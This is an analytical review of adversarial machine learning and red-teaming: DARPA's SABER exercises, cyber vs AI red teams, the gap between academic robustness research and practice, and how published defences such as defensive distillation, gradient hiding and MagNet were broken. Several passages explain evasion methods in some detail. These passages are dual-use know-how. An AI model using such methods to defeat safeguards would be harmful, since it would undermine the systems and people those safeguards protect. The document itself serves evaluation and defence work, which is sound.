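SABER uses a red team, a group with permission to act as the enemy, to attack a system supplied by a blue team. The red team can combine printed patches, hacking and electronic warfare, but the attack has to affect the AI. Hacking a camera feed to mislead the vehicle's model counts, but hacking the blue team's command posts does not.

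Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out the design as the programme's manager. There are two exercises of nine months each, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. One red team goal is to slow down a ground vehicle as it crosses difficult terrain, and the other is to make a drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

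R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its speed when not under attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, expressed on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The target is to raise R by 40% between the first experiment and the last.

The red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and T and C are both 0.8. With a weight of 0.5 on P and 0.25 on each of the others, R is 1.54. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises 44% to 2.22. Cheaper attacks increase the risk because more enemies can afford them, but a commander also needs to know how badly the vehicle performs, so DARPA should report the three parts separately.

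The formula has another problem in the drone exercise. The slides pair the drone's normal success rate with its failure rate under attack, so the red team would score lower for causing more failures. DARPA presumably intends to compare success rates in both conditions.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the program will test systems with white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access, where gray-box lies between white and black. Comparing the results should show how well secrecy protects a system. The red team has to gain access as part of the attack, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a patch in a vehicle's view. The program excludes language models. It aims to find weaknesses rather than fix them, though the red team will share its findings with the blue team.

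DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 but was still awarding contracts more than a year later. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Outsiders may never see the most useful ones, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve every publication.

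### Cyber red teams and AI red teams

Red-teaming is much older in computer security than in AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how it grew in the 1990s from isolated break-in tests into wider assessments that included physical security and attempts to trick staff.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, compared cyber red-teaming with AI red-teaming, using a review of 69 papers on the first and 99 on the second. The cyber papers covered more stages of an attack, but none described exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers described this, but none reported planning the engagement with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. These counts cover published research, which may differ from what working red teams do, especially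 when their work is secret.

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams lack three things that cyber red teams have. The first is a detailed threat model based on what real attackers do. Some researchers, for example, work hard to make a chatbot reveal something that anyone could find with a web search. AI red teams also often lack agreed rules on what they may attack and how to report flaws. OpenAI fixed a flaw that let outsiders extract training data, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Finally, much of the software AI red teams use is research code that nobody regularly maintains.

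Cyber red teams need to learn how models fail. They usually look for isolated mistakes that a small change to the code can fix, but many flaws in AI have no known fix. Ordinary computing has a few such flaws too, including Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Because Spectre has no general remedy, the industry blocks particular attacks and makes others harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating AI's lasting weaknesses the same way.

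Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming. Their opponents want separate arrangements, including different centres for reporting AI flaws, because they fear that rules made for ordinary software would hold the newer field back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it involves the AI.

The case for testing with a joint cyber and AI team is convincing. A cyber team might steal an administrator's password and relabel a helicopter contractor's old reports in a company's system, while an AI team might post false reports on public websites. The company needs to know which attack is easier, and only a team that can try both will find out. A joint team may still need separate rules for reporting the flaws it finds. Publishing an ordinary software flaw after a grace period pushes the maker to release a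 fix, but if no fix exists, publication may mostly help attackers. Sinha and colleagues accept that flaws without a fix may need longer timelines.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, and another might succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for adaptive attacks, which testers design with full knowledge of the finished defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that such attacks defeated thirteen published defences, all of which their inventors had already evaluated. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences in 2025, and these did little better.

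Even a tester who tries several attacks can report the results misleadingly. If one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 pictures and another fools it on a different 40, the model is 60% accurate against each. But an enemy can choose the better attack for each picture, which cuts the accuracy to 20%. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends reporting the lower figure.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats tests on a fixed list of attacks as a useful baseline for measuring vulnerability, but warns that attackers who know the defence will adapt to it. Adaptive attacks require more resources, which testers don't always have. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, identifies the one defence that the researchers couldn't attack adaptively within their budget. Other testers should do the same, so that readers don't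 mistake an incomplete test for a pass.

Field trials also have small sample sizes. If a drone completes all 140 test flights under attack, its true failure rate could still be about 2%. That estimate assumes the enemy attacks exactly as the red team did.

A test result can also go out of date. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so a patch that failed against the old model may work on the new one. Even if the model stays the same, someone may publish a better attack soon after the test.

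### Repeated tests and independent testers

Owners can rerun old attacks after every update to check whether the update has reopened a known weakness. This takes little effort once the attacks are in software such as Armory, but it won't find new weaknesses, so testers also have to add new attacks. They have to keep some of these secret, or developers may tune the system to pass the test. NIST avoided this in the TrojAI programme by keeping some of the backdoored models on its own machines.

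Independent testers have no product to defend and may think of attacks that the developer missed. Two teams that each find 60% of a system's flaws will together find about 84% if they search in unrelated ways, but only 60% if they run the same attacks from ART. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but they can lead every tester to miss the same flaws.

Public competitions bring in the widest range of ideas, which is probably why their participants have outperformed automated attacks on language models. Outsiders who test commercial models uninvited take a legal risk, though. Sinha and colleagues report that leading providers' terms often don't protect good-faith research. An army can't give hundreds of strangers access to a secret drone, but it can hire another team with the right clearances and different tools, and let that team finish its attacks before seeing anyone else's results.

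## How counter-AI practice differs from academic robustness research

A red team testing a drone and a university group writing a paper may attack the same model with the same software. The red team wants to know whether an enemy could make the mission fail, while the university group usually wants to know how accurate the model remains when someone changes its inputs by up to a stated amount. Answering one question may not answer the other, and people on each side have long complained that the other side studies the wrong problem.

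### Five differences

Researchers mostly protect a model, while practitioners protect the system or mission that the model serves. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook stops spam. Its software first checks whether a bot is acting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves unlike a normal user's. The image and text classifiers that researchers like to attack examine the post only after those checks. A spammer who always fools the image classifier still has to get past three other layers, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

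The academic attacker has to stay within a limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, but a real attacker can use any method within their means. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match without being caught by software that looks for copyrighted video. Pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. These changes are huge by mathematical measures, but viewers put up with them because they want to see the fight.

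In most robustness papers, an attack succeeds if the model returns a wrong label, but a practical attack can succeed without one. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an experiment in which a flat image of a person made real self-driving cars stop. The cars' software braked for anything shaped like a human, as its designers intended, so a test of the model's accuracy might have recorded no error.

Academics can publish an attack in full, though only 51% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with source code. DARPA, by contrast, must approve anything that participants in its SABER exercises publish. The two sides also disagree about whether secrecy is a defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They allow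 a defender to keep a small secret, such as a key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't discover it through queries. A drone's model hardly qualifies as such a secret, because if one drone were captured, its owners would have to train a new model and install it on every drone. Apruzzese and colleagues are more tolerant of secrecy, and think defences that work only against poorly informed attackers deserve study because most real attackers are poorly informed.

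Researchers and practitioners also need different evidence. A researcher can refute a defence with one successful attack within the defence's stated limits, and others can repeat the experiment on public data. A practitioner also needs to know whether anyone will bother to use that attack. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that many more common attacks already got past detectors, so he saw little reason to prioritise attacks computed to fool a model. Incident reports and company logs can inform that decision, but they contain little information about attacks that nobody has noticed or tried yet.

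### The argument against perturbation limits

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty defence papers that used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only up to a set norm, the mathematical size of the change. Their objections, together with the later evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues on what attacks cost, make up the following argument:

1. A defence improves security only if it hinders something a real attacker might do.
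2. Real attackers rarely need their changes to be tiny.
3. Norms are a poor measure of what people notice.
4. Attackers prefer the cheapest method that works, which is seldom a computed perturbation.
5. Robustness within the limit doesn't carry over to changes outside it.
6. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which helps an attacker who can simply keep trying ordinary inputs.

A high robustness score therefore says little about security, and raising it could even make a system less secure.

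Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an input nobody could distinguish from the original, and found none. People who might catch the attacker rarely have the original to compare. A guard looking at a disguised face, for example, doesn't have a picture of the undisguised one. Even if people had the original, norms would be the wrong measure of how noticeable a change is, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

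Gilmer and colleagues compare the famous stickers on stop signs with knocking the sign over, which takes no expertise and works from every angle. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, but this can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, while one person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners were partly waiting to see what their rivals did, so they probably didn't work for all 42 days, but a criminal would still have preferred the faster method.

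Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to other kinds of change, using the best defence then available for handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within its limit, a change of up to 0.3 to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits readable, the defence's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, typically within about six tries. The defence's designers had never claimed it would stop such changes, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the limit they chose.

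The point about ordinary inputs is weaker. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary ImageNet model mislabelled 9% of unaltered pictures and the most robust one 21%. Someone submitting random pictures until one was mislabelled would need about eleven tries against the ordinary model and five against the robust one. This helps a spammer, who can choose among thousands of messages, but not an army that has to hide one particular truck. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2018 critique and the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, dissented on this point in the critique. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

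### What the small problem is good for

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, agree that perturbation limits don't match real threats, but they reply that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. If the attacker can make every change within the limit, they can make the one that defeats the model.

This reasoning holds only if B includes A. It does when the attacker uploads a picture to a website and controls every pixel, but it may not when the attacker has to print a pattern that a distant camera must resolve, as RAND's patches showed. Failing a test on digital images is therefore a much more serious problem for a content filter than for a surveillance drone. Almost every ordinary model fails the test, so an owner can't use failures to decide which systems need attention first.

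Work on the small problem can also produce useful defences. The National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* describes experiments by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's team on software that detects malicious PDF files. The team trained detectors against an unrealistic attacker who could change any feature the detector measured, even if the change would break the file. It then tested them with EvadeML, a program that rewrites real PDFs while keeping them malicious. One detector resisted nearly all the attacks but became less accurate on ordinary files. Another, Hidost, resisted about 70%.

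The team then identified the features that a malicious file can't change without losing its harmful function. For Hidost, these were only 7 of roughly 1,000. When the simulated attacker used in training had to leave them unchanged, Hidost resisted every EvadeML attack. Detectors trained this way also withstood an attack that exploited a software bug and defeated a detector trained on EvadeML. Training on a realistic attack can evidently fit a detector too closely to that attack. Training on the abstract problem worked better once the researchers added a little knowledge of how malicious PDFs work.

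Bounded tests are most useful for rejecting weak defences with little effort. A defence that passes still needs to be tested against the changes a real attacker would make.

### Language models are harder to measure

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that research on language models no longer has even this small, clear problem to work on. An image classifier is wrong if it calls a cat a dog, but there is no formula for whether a language model's answer is "harmful". Attackers can write anything they like, and in some studies they can also retrain the model.

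Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. A defence can also look better than it is if it resembles the judge. For example, if a model gives 100 harmful answers, the judge recognises 80 of them and a new filter blocks the same 80, the measured success rate falls to zero while 20 harmful answers still get through. Other researchers may be unable to check the result because companies often change their models without announcing it.

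How hard it is to tell whether an attack worked depends on the attack. Prompt injection often has a clear outcome, such as whether the assistant forwarded the files. Membership inference has become harder to judge. A model that can summarize the plot of a Harry Potter novel may have been trained on the book or only on reviews of it, and researchers can rarely afford to retrain the model without the book to find out.

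The paper's title overstates its argument. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved. The 2026 system cards partly support this view. Known injections rarely work on the newest models, but a strong automated attacker still often succeeds.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Both views seem right. Researchers on language models have dropped the limits that Gilmer and colleagues objected to, and have found progress much harder to measure as a result. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper should state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it by that aim.

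### What practitioners say and what their logs contain

If computed attacks were common, people who run machine-learning systems should have seen some. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys, including one from 2020 in which Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations about adversarial machine learning. Most didn't know how to respond to such attacks, and poisoning was their biggest concern. *Ares* (2022) quotes a participant, apparently in the same survey, who said the subject "looks futuristic". *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey, probably also this one, in which almost 90% of organisations said they weren't equipped to protect their models.

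In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?" Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, comparing the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. All six were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that the attacker had information few outsiders could get.

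These surveys are better evidence of attitudes than of how often attacks happen. An organisation without the tools to detect an attack can't report one, and "Why do so?" may reflect ignorance as much as experience. Forecasters, by contrast, have overestimated attacks. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

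They also examined the records of a commercial phishing-page detector. In July 2022 it couldn't confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The phishers had mostly used simple tricks. For example, they changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Such tricks are decades old and need no gradients. In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't prove that real attackers never compute gradients.

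Their search covered only pages the detector was uncertain about. A good computed attack can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits did, and a phishing page that worked this well would never have reached the analysts. The study is good evidence of what ordinary phishers do, but it could have missed the most capable ones.

Little new evidence of computed attacks has appeared since. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network monitor, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese's group. The attacks that have become much better documented, large-scale distillation and hidden instructions on web pages, don't need the target's gradients either.

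### Four defences on an Army slide

Practitioners have sometimes missed research they needed. In his May 2022 briefing, Bastian listed nine algorithmic defences against counter-AI, including four that researchers had broken or weakened by early 2018.

| Defence | Attacker's access, according to the slide | Attack published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient hiding | white-box and black-box | February 2018 | six of seven such defences beaten completely, one partly |
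| Defensive distillation | black-box | July and August 2016 | 96.4% success, then 100% |
| MagNet | black-box | November 2017 | 99% to 100% success |
| Defense-GAN | white-box and black-box | February 2018 | accuracy down to 55% |

**Gradient hiding** deprives an attacker of useful slopes. Suppose software rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the classifier sees it. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero and the fast gradient sign method fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got round such defences by running the picture through them as usual but computing the slopes with a smooth approximation in place of the step that hid them. For rounding, the attacker can compute the slopes as if the step did nothing. The results are slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Seven of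 nine defences from a single 2018 conference depended on hidden gradients.

**Defensive distillation** trains a network on the softened outputs of another, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defense worked by inflating the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. With raw scores of 3 for "truck" and 1 for "car", the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.88, and an attacker can measure how small changes to the input affect it. With scores of 30 and 10, the probability is so close to 1 that a computer may round it to 1, which hides the effect of small changes. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, and dividing the scores by ten makes the effect measurable again. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shrank the scores in this way and made two other small changes to a standard attack. A month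 later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reported new attacks that succeeded every time.

MagNet rejects inputs that look unlike the training data and alters the rest to resemble it more closely. Its inventors claimed only that it would stop an attacker who knew about the defence but not its parameters. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) worked under the same condition. They trained their own copies of MagNet's components and altered pictures to fool those copies, and the pictures also fooled the original. MagNet made the attack slightly harder, because the changes had to be between a third and a half larger than without it.

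Defense-GAN (2018), which replaces each input with the closest picture that an image generator can produce, held up best. Athalye and colleagues found that an attacker could, in theory, reduce accuracy to zero by searching the generator's own pictures for ones that the classifier gets wrong. Imperfections in the real generator made that attack fail, and their practical attack left the classifier right 55% of the time.

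The survey Bastian cited for all four defences, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) by Chakraborty and colleagues, warns that an attacker can easily get round gradient hiding by training a stand-in model. It also warns that newer black-box attacks easily avoid defensive distillation, yet Bastian listed distillation as a defence against black-box attackers. His slides were an overview, not official instructions, and he may have added caveats when he spoke. He also included adversarial training, which survived the tests by Athalye and colleagues, and recommended monitoring the whole system.

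Still, the slide came nearly six years after the first attack on defensive distillation. Academic papers can be out of date too. Two of the method's inventors accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it. A year later, *Defense-GAN* still described it as effective against white-box attacks, the kind Carlini and Wagner had used to break it.

Most of these defences had looked good because the available attacks weren't designed to beat them. After breaking MagNet, Carlini and Wagner advised inventors to attack a copy of their own defence before claiming that it worked. Many didn't, and Nasr and colleagues broke twelve more defences in 2025. People who write guidance can't run every such test, but they can look for papers that attack a defence, then print the strongest result and its date beside the recommendation. They can also check whether a defence scores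 better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, which Gilmer and colleagues describe as a warning sign. If it does, the stronger attack probably wasn't working properly.

### What each side has taken from the other

The two groups overlap more than one might expect from their arguments. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and the 2024 edition of NIST's guide, which also had an academic co-author, Alina Oprea. The guide gives researchers and practitioners common names for attacks. They need these because Apruzzese and colleagues found that some papers used "white-box" for an attacker who knew the training data and others for one who didn't. The guide also includes what researchers had learned from broken defences, which is why NIST warns that no defence is foolproof.

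Practitioners have adopted the threat model as well. In 2023, Kegelmeyer told national-security developers to write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy, and to spend 1% of a project's initial budget on this. He judged most of the early evasion research unrealistic by that standard, because the attacker knew everything about the model and could change every pixel but had to keep the changes invisible. The attack that adds fake tumours to hospital scans came closer to meeting the standard, since it specified a particular victim, the medical expertise required and the need to get malware onto the hospital's network.

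Researchers are slowly starting to use incident reports and company logs, and to consider whole systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% never mentioned costs. Most (63%) were about images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are active every day. Academics often can't access the systems that companies run, so Apruzzese and colleagues ask companies to pay outsiders who find flaws and to publish outlines of their systems. The researchers published such an outline of Facebook's spam defences without releasing the models.
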